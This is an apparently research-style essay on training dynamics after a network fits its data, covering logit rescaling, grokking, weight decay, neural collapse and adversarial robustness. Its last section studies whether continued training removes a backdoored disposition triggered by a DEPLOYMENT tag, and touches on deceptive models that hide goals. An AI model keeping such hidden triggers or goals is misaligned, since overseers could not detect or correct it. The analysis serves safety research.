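After a model fits its training data, cross-entropy can keep falling because the logits get larger or because the model changes how it computes them. In a linear classifier, gradient descent does both, but soon almost all of the change is growth in the logits. Evidence from small networks is mostly similar. The distinction is harder to draw in a transformer, because larger attention weights can change the model's answers, while larger weights just before a normalisation layer may have no effect on the output.

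### Four tests

A rescaling multiplies all the logits, on every input, by the same positive factor. A reorganisation changes which features or internal computations produce the output. Some changes are neither; for example, a network might keep the same features but become more confident about cats than about dogs.

| Test | Result of a pure rescaling | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the later logits by a constant (a temperature) | One constant restores the earlier logits on every input | Misses internal changes that leave the logits alone |
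| Compare top answers | No input changes its top answer | Other changes can also preserve the top answers |
| Compare normalised margins | No change, if all the weights grow by one factor | Unreliable in deep networks |
| Compare the directions of the weights | No change, if all the weights grow by one factor | Unreliable in deep networks |

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised correcting overconfident classifiers with a temperature, a constant that divides all the logits and is chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out data. To test whether the later logits are a rescaling of the earlier ones, one would instead choose the constant that brings the two closest together.

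Matching top answers are weaker evidence of rescaling than a successful temperature test. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that among linear changes to the logits, only rescaling always preserves the top answer, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which the softmax ignores. But nonlinear changes, such as using a different temperature for each input, can preserve it too.

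The tests on the weights can mislead in deep networks because different weights can produce the same function. In the network v · max(0, wx), changing the weights from v = 4 and w = 1 to v = w = 2 leaves the output the same on every input, but it turns the weight vector by 31° and raises the normalised margin on x = 1 from 4/17 to 4/8.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, suggests testing for the max-margin effect in the last hidden layer by checking whether the normalised margin of its features keeps rising after the training error reaches zero. This treats the output layer as a linear classifier, which avoids the problem of equivalent weights in earlier layers. The margin should also be divided by the size of the features, since larger features raise it without any change in direction.

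Rescaling the logits can still affect what a language model writes, because these models usually sample from their probabilities. If a word has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, doubling the logits cuts the 1% to 0.01%. Rescaling can also change which phrase is most likely. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Two words are equally likely after A, while one word follows B 90% of the time. The most likely two-word phrase starts with B and has a probability of 36%. After the logits double, that phrase has a probability of 30%, and each phrase starting with A has 35%. Mattei and Loureiro explain that this happens because applying a temperature to each word separately is not the same as applying it to whole sequences.

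### Turning and growth in the linear case

In the linear theorem, the length of the weights grows like log t, so its relative growth per step is

1/(t log t).

The angle θ between the weights and the max-margin direction is roughly C/log t, where C depends on the data and the starting weights. It shrinks per step by

C/(t log² t).

Dividing the second rate by the first gives C/log t, which equals θ. Each 1% of growth in the weights therefore reduces the remaining angle by about 1%. In the earlier two-point example, the angle at t = 10⁶ is 2.6°, so the weights turn by 0.026° as they grow by 1%.

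Turning becomes a vanishing share of the weight vector's change, but from time T onwards it still adds up to C/log T, while the vector's length grows without limit. In the two-point example, 4.6° of turning remain at t = 1,000. If inputs pointed in every direction of the plane equally often, this turn would eventually change the classifier's answer on 4.6/180, or 2.6%, of them, and no temperature could undo those changes.

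Wang, Min and Wu (2023) proved in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* that, under mild conditions on the data, the direction error shrinks no faster than 1/log t, because the weights enter a region where the gradient has almost no component towards the max-margin line. To fix this, they multiply the weights by a constant, which moves the weights out of that region without changing any predictions.

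Even a pure rescaling can affect what the model learns next, as the two-point example shows. The difference between the two weights settles at −0.69. Doubling both weights makes it −1.39, and gradient descent then brings it back to −0.69. The sum of the weights stays at least twice as large as before, so the angle at least halves. Wang and colleagues repeat this rescaling between normalised gradient steps, and the direction error then shrinks exponentially.

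The balance between growth and turning also depends on the data and the optimiser. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single output layer with 128 possible answers on fresh random examples at every step, using a fixed "teacher" layer to supply the correct answers. They calculated the loss that the teacher's direction would give at the model's current weight norm and attributed the rest to the error in the model's direction.

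With gradient descent on mini-batches, the two parts shrank at nearly the same rate, like t^(−0.35) and t^(−0.33). With Adam, the part due to scale shrank like t^(−0.48) and the part due to direction like t^(−0.08). At those rates, a thousandfold increase in steps would cut the first part by a factor of 28 and the second by a factor of 1.7. The linear theorem does not cover this experiment, because fresh random examples can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two answers. Still, the comparison suggests that Adam can shift late training further towards growth in scale.

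### A CIFAR-10 run in detail

Soudry and colleagues recorded more checkpoints from their CIFAR-10 run than the two late ones described at the start. The norm in the table is the last layer's.

| Passes through the data | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
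| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between passes 50 and 4,000, the norm doubled and the validation loss more than doubled, while the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. Soudry and colleagues use the run to illustrate how a network might keep improving after it fits its training data. But 3.3 of those points came by pass 400, before the training error reached zero. The last 2,000 passes reduced the error by only 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. This difference deserves little weight, especially since Soudry and colleagues also report a final error of 8.3% for the same experiment.

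A rescaling could account for most of the change over those last 2,000 passes. If one typical margin determined the training loss, that margin would have grown from 9.2 to 10.4, or by 13%. On a confidently misclassified image, the loss is roughly proportional to the size of the logits, so multiplying them by 1.13 would raise it by about 13%. The validation loss rose by 17%. These estimates are rough, and they don't rule out a reorganisation. The error rate could be the same even if the network newly got 50 images right and 48 wrong. Comparing its answers image by image would settle this, but the table gives only averages.

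Test loss and test error also diverge in other image classifiers. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that the late rise in test loss came entirely from misclassified images. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, and the network became more confident about both groups, as would happen if its logits were scaled up. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues found that test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. That network must have changed in some other way too, because rescaling the logits cannot change the error rate.

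### Naïve loss minimisation

Prieto and colleagues measured how much of each update goes into naïve loss minimisation, their term for lowering the training loss by scaling up all the logits. Once a homogeneous network fits the data, scaling up all its weights has this effect. In many other networks, scaling up the last layer is enough.

Researchers trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to zero at 113. After the networks fit the data perfectly, the updates quickly aligned with the weights, most strongly in the later layers. In the output layers, the cosine of the angle between updates and weights reached 0.9.

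An update whose cosine with a layer's weights is 0.9 can still do more than rescale them. The part of the update perpendicular to the weights is 0.44 times as long as the whole update, so each 1% of growth turns the weights by about 0.28°, ten times as much as in the two-point example at t = 10⁶.

Logit growth also weakens later updates, because the gradient shrinks as the margins rise. This slows any change to the network's computation under ordinary gradient descent. Adam partly compensates by dividing updates by the recent size of the gradient, until softmax collapse removes the gradient.

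To test whether scaling was getting in the way, Prieto and colleagues removed it. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, subtracts the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights w:

g − (w·g / w·w) w.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), ⊥Grad would discard the lengthening component of 0.054 and keep the turning component of 0.117. On the arithmetic tasks, it removed grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. This is good evidence that the lengthening component caused the delay in those networks.

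The effect was smaller on more ordinary tasks. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100, barely changed on CIFAR-10, and fell slightly on the much larger ImageNet. A small language model had the correct next token among its top five predictions 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for standard training. The standard runs used weight decay, which already limits weight growth, so there may have been less scaling to remove.

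### When larger weights change the answer

Scaling the last layer of a transformer rescales its logits, but scaling its attention weights does not. Attention combines information from different tokens. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of a query vector and that token's key vector. A softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the output is the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by those proportions.

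Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 and values of +1 and −4, respectively. The model answers plus if the output is positive.

| Scores | Proportions | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | −0.34 | Minus |
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | +0.40 | Plus |
| 4 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | +0.91 | Plus |

Doubling the scores changes the mixture enough to reverse the answer, and dividing the output by a positive constant cannot undo that. Doubling both the query and key weights multiplies the scores by four, as in the last row. This changes the model's behavior even though the weights have only increased in size and still have the same direction.

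Attention becomes nearly all-or-nothing as the scores grow. *Learning Less Is More* gives a formula for how far apart they must be. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) shows that for one of N tokens to receive a proportion of at least 1 − ε, the gap between the highest and lowest scores must be at least

log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε).

For a proportion of 99%, this is 4.6 with two tokens and 11.5 with a thousand.

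*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) calls a transformer in the limit of infinitely large weights a saturated network. In this limit, each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens that tie for the highest score and ignores the rest. The paper proves that a transformer approaches such a network if all its weights keep growing at the same rate.

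One study tested how close real models come to saturation by multiplying all their weights by 1,000 and comparing the internal representations before and after. In the final layers of the language models T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. For RoBERTa it was 0.65. Smaller transformers trained for the study reached 1.00, and most of their attention heads attended either to about one token or evenly to the whole text. Once attention has saturated, further weight growth hardly changes how it mixes the tokens, so the growth acts more like a rescaling.

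Engineers often limit attention scores because extreme ones can destabilise training. The common remedy, described in *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), is to normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them. This removes the effect of their raw size, but models often learn extra multipliers that can still grow. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose slowly and then levelled off. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for predictions from tables, the multipliers kept growing even with normalisation. Its developers removed some of them and applied weight decay to the coefficient that remained.

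### When larger weights change nothing

Some weights can grow without affecting the output because of layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides the result by its length. Activations of (3, 1) become (1, −1) after the subtraction and (0.71, −0.71) after the division. Doubling the weights that produced them gives (6, 2), which normalises to the same values, so this growth neither rescales the logits nor changes the computation.

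This works only if everything that enters the normalisation grows by the same factor. With residual connections, a normalisation layer usually receives the sum of several layers' outputs. Doubling the weights of one of those layers increases its share of the sum and can change the answer.

If the output does not depend on the norm of the weights, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, each gradient step then increases the norm slightly, so the norm can rise during training even though a larger norm does not lower the loss.

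T5's weights seem to have grown largely in this way. Merrill and colleagues examined 104 checkpoints from its pretraining and found that the weight norm grew like √t. The cosine between the updates and the weights peaked at about 0.15 and then fell towards zero, whereas Prieto and colleagues measured 0.9 in their small networks. This difference is unsurprising, since the same text can have different continuations in the pretraining data, so the model can't fit the data perfectly. The growth of T5's weights is therefore poor evidence of naïve loss minimisation.

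Successive checkpoints became increasingly similar in direction, which Merrill and colleagues interpret as a sign of convergence. But updates of constant size in random directions would also produce this similarity, along with a norm that grows like √t, even though the weights would still turn by about 45° each time the length of training doubled. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart would better test whether the direction has settled.

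## Experiments on what changes inside a network after it fits its training data

Small networks can switch to a different method of computing their answers long after they fit their training data. Researchers have observed this switch in detail, and it involves far more than rescaling the logits. In the best-studied case, however, weight decay appears to cause much of the change. A late gain in robustness that also looked like a reorganisation came mostly from rounding errors, a weakness in Adam and tests that were too easy.

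### How a small transformer learns to add

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained on the whole set at every step, using AdamW with a strong weight decay of λ = 1. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

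By then the network was adding numbers with trigonometry:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which adds their angles.
3. It gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

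The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. Sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the logits, performance fell to chance. Deleting everything except these frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the remnants of the memorised answers were slightly hurting performance.

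They then used the circuit to analyze earlier stages of training. At each stage, they measured the loss using only the five frequencies and the training loss with those frequencies removed.

| Passes | Test loss | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

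The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat for 8,000 passes while the network shifted from memorising answers to computing them with trigonometry. A flat loss or error rate, like the one in the CIFAR-10 run, is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped changing internally.

The change in the size of the weights suggests that weight decay drove the improvement in test performance. The weights shrank smoothly while the circuit formed and sharply when test performance improved, whereas cross-entropy alone would have made them grow. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

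Networks trained on other arithmetic tasks can learn similar circuits. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition, although the task had seemed to need a messier algorithm. The structure becomes clear once the numbers are relabelled by their discrete logarithms.

### Why trigonometry gives a large margin

A network could add modulo 113 in many ways. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that in any max-margin solution for addition modulo p, each neuron's weights form cosine waves of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons and an activation that squares its input. Other solutions also fit all the data, but with smaller margins.

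A short calculation shows why using several frequencies helps. If every frequency in use has the same strength and the strengths add up to 1, the correct answer always scores 1.

| Frequencies used (modulus 113) | Score of the best wrong answer | Gap to the correct answer | Gap ÷ √(number of frequencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Nanda and colleagues' 5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
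| All 56 | −0.009 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

With one frequency, some wrong answer always lies only 3.2° from the correct one. Wrong answers that score well at one frequency usually score badly at others, so adding frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score.

The last column matters because the theorem uses an unusual norm. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its size, and the norm adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so spreading the same output over more neurons doesn't increase the norm. The ordinary Euclidean norm adds up squares. With n equal groups of neurons and a fixed Euclidean norm, the total output shrinks like 1/√n, so the five frequencies do better than all 56 by that measure. This may be why Nanda and colleagues' network used so few, but the calculation is only suggestive because a transformer is not a squared-activation network.

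The theorem does not explain grokking by itself, because it assumes that the training set contains every possible pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. Morwani and colleagues also used explicit regularisation in their experiments. They rely on an earlier result that the best solution approaches the maximum normalised margin as regularisation becomes very weak. Their work therefore supports weak weight decay as a cause at least as much as it supports cross-entropy alone. For cross-entropy alone, the theory of deep networks guarantees only a KKT point.

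### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delayed generalisation in grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training pairs and one that computes the general rule. Cross-entropy strengthens both circuits, while weight decay shrinks them. The more efficient circuit wins, where efficiency means producing larger logits for the same weight norm. Efficiency in this sense is nearly the same as normalised margin.

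On this account, grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then lowers its total loss by shifting weight to the general circuit.

A memorising circuit has to store something for each new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions. They studied memorisation in networks trained on random labels, and the general circuit in networks that relied on it almost entirely.

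There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorisation is more efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay barely affected the final accuracy.

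In ungrokking, further training on a subset of the data destroyed the networks' correct behaviour on other inputs, even though they already answered every example in the subset correctly. Training on examples that a model already gets right can therefore replace a general rule with a narrow one.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with only partial generalisation. One levelled off at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support for their theory, which allowed for such cases but did not require them. They also suspect that many of these networks would have generalised further with longer training.

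### How much depends on weight decay

The strength of weight decay greatly affects how soon a network generalises. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied it in networks learning arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs per setting. Every run generalised at strengths from 0.1 to 1, and runs at 1 did so about six times sooner than runs at 0.1. Only three of the ten runs generalised at 2, and none did at 5, where the decay was probably too strong for the network to learn the task.

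No run generalised with weight decay λ = 0.01 or 0.001 either, but these runs may have been too short to show whether weak decay works. The theory in the same paper predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ, so grokking would take about ten times as long at 0.01 as at 0.1. The weights in these runs had only begun to shrink.

The reason for this timing is easiest to see in a linear model. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. The loss has zero gradient along these directions, so only weight decay removes the part of the starting weights that lies along them. The third feature's weight in the earlier two-point example was one such direction, and any decay would have shrunk it to zero. If this leftover part of the weights affects predictions on new inputs, test accuracy improves only as the decay removes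 it.

However, smaller weights alone may not be enough for generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a control that matched weight norms and found that the concentration of the network's internal representation in fewer directions was the better immediate predictor of generalisation.

### Can the loss do it alone?

Grokking can occur without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias also favours the general circuit, but acts more slowly than weight decay does. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) supports this possibility with a statistical model in which delayed generalisation still occurs without weight decay.

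Networks trained without weight decay often fail to grok for a numerical reason. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without regularisation and tracked how many examples had reached softmax collapse, where the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero. With medium-sized training sets, test accuracy started to rise, then stopped when collapse began. Calculating the softmax in 64 bits instead of 32 let accuracy rise further. With small training sets, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, which would explain why researchers often saw no grokking without weight decay.

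Prieto and colleagues also artificially set the correct answer's gradient to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way. This is strong evidence that rounding, not the loss itself, blocked learning.

Their two remedies both produce generalisation without weight decay, but neither isolates the effect of ordinary cross-entropy. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. With two opposite logits, z and −z, the loss then falls like 1/z² instead of exponentially. In linear models, losses with such polynomial tails do not generally lead to the max-margin direction, so StableMax changes the property that the theorems depend on. However, the weights grew substantially while these networks generalised, which shows that grokking does not require a shrinking weight norm.

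The other remedy is ⊥Grad, the optimiser described earlier. A transformer trained with it on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. But ⊥Grad discards the part of each gradient that lengthens the weight vector, so it has part of the effect of weight decay.

Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their corrected formula differs from ordinary cross-entropy only in rounding. They trained a two-layer network without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard formula, test accuracy rose to 61% until the margins reached the 32-bit threshold around step 1,250. The loss then spiked, and accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected formula, accuracy kept rising and reached 85%.

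Cross-entropy and Adam can therefore produce much of the generalisation in this task without weight decay, but the evidence that they can produce all of it is weaker. The same kind of network reached 100% test accuracy with a weight decay of 0.2 and the corrected formula, although Adam's ε also differed between the two experiments. The run without weight decay also did not show the long delay seen in Nanda and colleagues' work, since its test accuracy was already 61% by step 1,250.

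Weight decay does not remove the numerical problem either. On a + b modulo 31 with λ = 1, networks averaged 94% test accuracy with the standard formula and 100% with the corrected one. All five corrected runs also generalised sooner. Grokking studies that used 32-bit arithmetic may therefore have mixed the effects of the loss with those of rounding.

Very long training without weight decay can also undo the benefit. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that test performance collapsed again after roughly ten million steps on the same training set. Continued weight growth could be the cause, but so could rounding errors and unstable steps, which are most likely in runs this long. An experiment would have to rule these out before attributing the collapse to weight growth.

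### Neural collapse

Image classifiers also change in a regular way after they fit their training data. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined the activations just before the output layer, which serve as the features for the final linear classifier. They tested three network designs on seven image datasets and found four related changes:

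- The features of all training images in a class converge towards a single point, the class average.
- After subtracting the overall average, the class averages become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches 96°.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
- The classifier comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the image's features.

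Together, these changes are called neural collapse. Multiplying all the features by a constant could not produce them, because it would not change the spread within each class relative to the distances between classes. The network has to map different training images of a dog to the same last-layer features.

Papyan and colleagues also report that in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy improved after the network reached nearly perfect training accuracy, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The comparison favours the end of training, though, because they tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination and kept the model with the best test error in the last epoch. They also cut the learning rate twice during each run, which often improves accuracy by itself.

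*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse is much less complete on test images, and that in several settings networks that collapsed more on the training set did worse on test data. The network seems to reorganise how it represents its training examples, but this doesn't necessarily carry over to other inputs.

Papyan and colleagues trained all their networks with weight decay, so their experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the loss. But Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, cite a 2025 proof that cross-entropy without regularisation can produce neural collapse in a simplified model that treats the features as freely adjustable numbers and passes them through a single linear layer.

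When Garrod and colleagues added more linear layers, neural collapse was no longer the best solution. With at least three layers after the features and four or more classes, neural collapse is still a local optimum, but other arrangements achieve a larger margin for the same weight norm. These arrangements use fewer dimensions, which helps because a product of several matrices is larger, for the same weight norm, when each matrix concentrates its weight in a few directions.

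The table compares neural collapse with an arrangement that spaces the classes evenly around a circle, using an example with ten classes and four layers after the features. Each of the five matrices (the features and the four layers) has a norm of 1.

| | Neural collapse | Ten classes on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between neighbouring classes | 96° | 36° |
| Overall size of the logits | 0.012 | 0.25 |
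| Gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one | 0.0041 | 0.0068 |

The circle separates the classes much less well, but its logits are 20 times as large, so the gap is wider. Garrod and colleagues proved that the circle becomes the best arrangement among a natural class of solutions as the number of layers grows. It is a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margin when features have a limited number of dimensions.

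This complicates the idea that maximising the margin improves a network's internal organisation. Maximising the margin relative to the weight norm can increase confidence while reducing separation, and Garrod and colleagues suggest that such solutions would generalise worse. Gradient descent does not always find them. In very wide networks, random starting weights steer early training towards neural collapse, which may explain why neural collapse is so common in practice. The model's linear layers are far simpler than the layers of a real network, so the result mainly shows that the arrangement favoured by the loss can depend on the architecture.

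### When the largest margin belongs to the simplest function

One hope is that late training simplifies what a network computes. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proved that the max-margin solution is as simple as possible in one setting. The networks have two layers and use Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant α instead of replacing them with zero. The training data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example x the set also contains −x with the opposite label.

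In such a network, every solution with the largest possible margin is a linear classifier, although the network could represent much more complicated boundaries. The proof pairs each neuron with its mirror image. If φ is Leaky ReLU, then

φ(w·x) − φ(−w·x) = (1 + α) w·x,

so the bends in the two neurons cancel and leave a linear function. On symmetric data, replacing neurons with such pairs never lowers the normalised margin.

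From small enough starting weights, gradient descent in continuous time converges to this linear solution. But the simplification starts well before the network fits the data, when the neurons line up along two opposite directions near the beginning of training. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that further training would simplify a network that had already found a complicated solution.

Simplicity and margin can also conflict. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient descent converge to a linear classifier even though a nonlinear one has a larger margin. The early bias toward a simple function then persists no matter how long training continues.

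### Late robustness that mostly disappeared

In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported that networks became robust to adversarial attacks long after their test accuracy had levelled off. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. They called this delayed robustness a form of grokking and attributed it to the boundaries between the network's linear pieces moving away from the training examples late in training.

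van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced the effect in December 2026 and traced most of it to faults in the training and testing. The original attack follows the gradient of the loss to find a damaging change to the image. After softmax collapse that gradient is no longer informative, so the attack fails even if a damaging change exists.

Shrinking the logits before calculating the loss fixed the attack by restoring the gradient without changing the network's answers. Under the corrected attack, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost almost all of its apparent robustness. In smaller networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, calculating the training loss in 64 bits prevented the late robustness from appearing.

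The effect also appeared with squared loss, which has no softmax to collapse. In that case Adam caused it by taking steps that were too large once the gradients were tiny. The training loss became unstable, and many neurons stopped responding to any training image. At about the same time, the number of linear pieces near the training examples fell, as Humayun and colleagues had observed. Increasing Adam's ε, or using a version of Adam that limits this amplification, removed both the instability and the late robustness.

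Some of these networks did change internally, but an unstable optimiser caused the change, which eventually damaged their accuracy. Some robustness on MNIST remained under the stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even these attacks may miss some damaging changes to the input, or that the instability slightly regularises the network.

Papyan and colleagues based their claim that neural collapse improves robustness on a different attack, DeepFool, which they ran on 100 test images per combination. Their networks trained for far fewer steps, so the same fault is less likely, but a stronger attack would be a useful check on both their claim and Lyu and Li's finding that longer training made MNIST networks more robust.

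### What carries over to language models

Cross-entropy, weight decay and the optimiser all contribute to these late changes. The strongest evidence for weight decay comes from grokking, where its strength largely determines when the network generalises, and the weights shrink as the network comes to rely on the general circuit. The best evidence for cross-entropy is the proof of neural collapse in the one-layer model and Barron and colleagues' run without weight decay. Most of the grokking experiments used Adam, so even a run without weight decay does not separate the effect of the loss from that of Adam.

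Modular arithmetic also makes a large reorganisation unusually likely. One exact rule covers every input, and Varma and colleagues' explanation requires that no circuits of intermediate quality exist between those that memorise the data and those that apply the rule. They expect language models to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they develop, so any improvement would probably be more gradual. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more circuits and that their own measurements apply only to this one task.

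The input format also affects whether test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual format, which gives each number its own separate feature, with random 14-digit binary codes. This made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

Some evidence comes from a task closer to language modelling. Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues on in-context learning, the ability to use examples given in the prompt. Transformers trained without weight decay later replaced this ability with answers stored in their weights, but the ability remained strong in those trained with weight decay. This fits the efficiency account and suggests that late training without weight decay can reorganise a model in unwelcome ways.

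The largest practical difference between Nanda and colleagues' experiment and ordinary fine-tuning is the amount of weight decay. The trigonometric circuit in their network formed over 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. Over those steps, weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight to about 1/3,000 of its original size. In the fine-tuning recipe described earlier, a decay of 0.1 would have shrunk it by less than 0.4%. If removing the old circuit depends on weight decay, ordinary fine-tuning ends long before decay could remove it.

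## Would continued pressure remove a disposition that training never triggers?

In a linear classifier, growing margins never remove a disposition that depends on a feature missing from the training data. The growing weights on other features can outweigh it on some inputs, but only after very long training. Weight decay removes it much sooner. Deep networks are harder to predict because inputs share weights, so training on one prompt can weaken or strengthen the response to another.

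### The hopeful argument

The case for expecting continued training to remove an unexpressed disposition rests on four premises:

- Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so some pressure on the weights always remains.
- The disposition costs the model something even on inputs that do not trigger it.
- Removing the disposition is among the cheapest ways to enlarge the margins.
- Training lasts long enough to finish the job.

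If all four hold, a developer could remove the hostile reply to the DEPLOYMENT tag by training on ordinary questions, without discovering the tag.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so its gradient never fully vanishes. A familiar argument about deceptive AI depends on the loss reaching zero, which would end training. A model that behaves well only to protect a hidden goal could reach zero loss just as an honest model could, and training could not then favour one over the other. This is close to right after softmax collapse, or under a pass/fail reward when every sampled attempt succeeds. But even a gradient that never vanishes may not point towards removing the disposition.

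### A three-weight example

This example reuses the earlier two-point setup, with its extra feature that is always zero in training, but counts each point once. The points are (0.5, 1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0), both labeled plus, and training uses the exponential loss in continuous time. The first two weights start at zero. The third starts at −3, which disposes the classifier to answer minus when the third feature is large, although the desired answer is always plus.

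As before, the third weight gets no gradient and never moves. The other two rise together, and their sum s equals the margin on both points:

ds/dt = 4e^(−s), so s = log(1 + 4t).

On (0, 0, 1), which contains only the trigger feature, the score stays at −3 forever. But a trigger usually comes with ordinary content, as when the tag precedes an ordinary question. The input (0.5, 1.5, 5) is a training point with a strong trigger added, and its score is s − 15. The answer changes to plus when s passes 15, at t ≈ 817,000, even though the third weight is still −3. If the trigger had strength 6 instead of 5, the answer would stay minus until about t = 16 million.

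If we add weight decay of 0.01, the sum s settles near 4.5, where the gradient of the loss balances the decay. The third weight gets no gradient from the loss, so it shrinks as −3e^(−0.01t), halving every 69 time units.

| Time t | Third weight, no decay | Score on (0.5, 1.5, 5), no decay | Third weight, with decay | Score on (0.5, 1.5, 5), with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −15 | −3 | −15 |
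| 120 | −3 | −8.8 | −0.90 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | −3 | −6.7 | −0.0001 | +4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | −3 | +0.2 | 0 | +4.5 |

With decay, the answer changes near t = 120, almost 7,000 times sooner, even though the training margins stop at 4.5. The decay erases the disposition, and the growth of the margins contributes little.

However, decay would also weaken a useful skill that depended on a missing feature, at the same rate as the unwanted disposition. It doesn't teach the wanted answer either. On (0, 0, 1), the score approaches zero from below, so the classifier ends up undecided. Decay is also far too slow to matter in the fine-tuning recipe described earlier.

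### Does the disposition cost anything?

In the three-weight example without decay, setting the third weight to zero at t = 1,000 would remove the disposition and raise the normalised margin from 1.26 to its maximum of 1.41, but it wouldn't change the training loss. Gradient descent changes weights only to reduce the loss, so it leaves the third weight at −3. The disposition therefore remains even as the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction.

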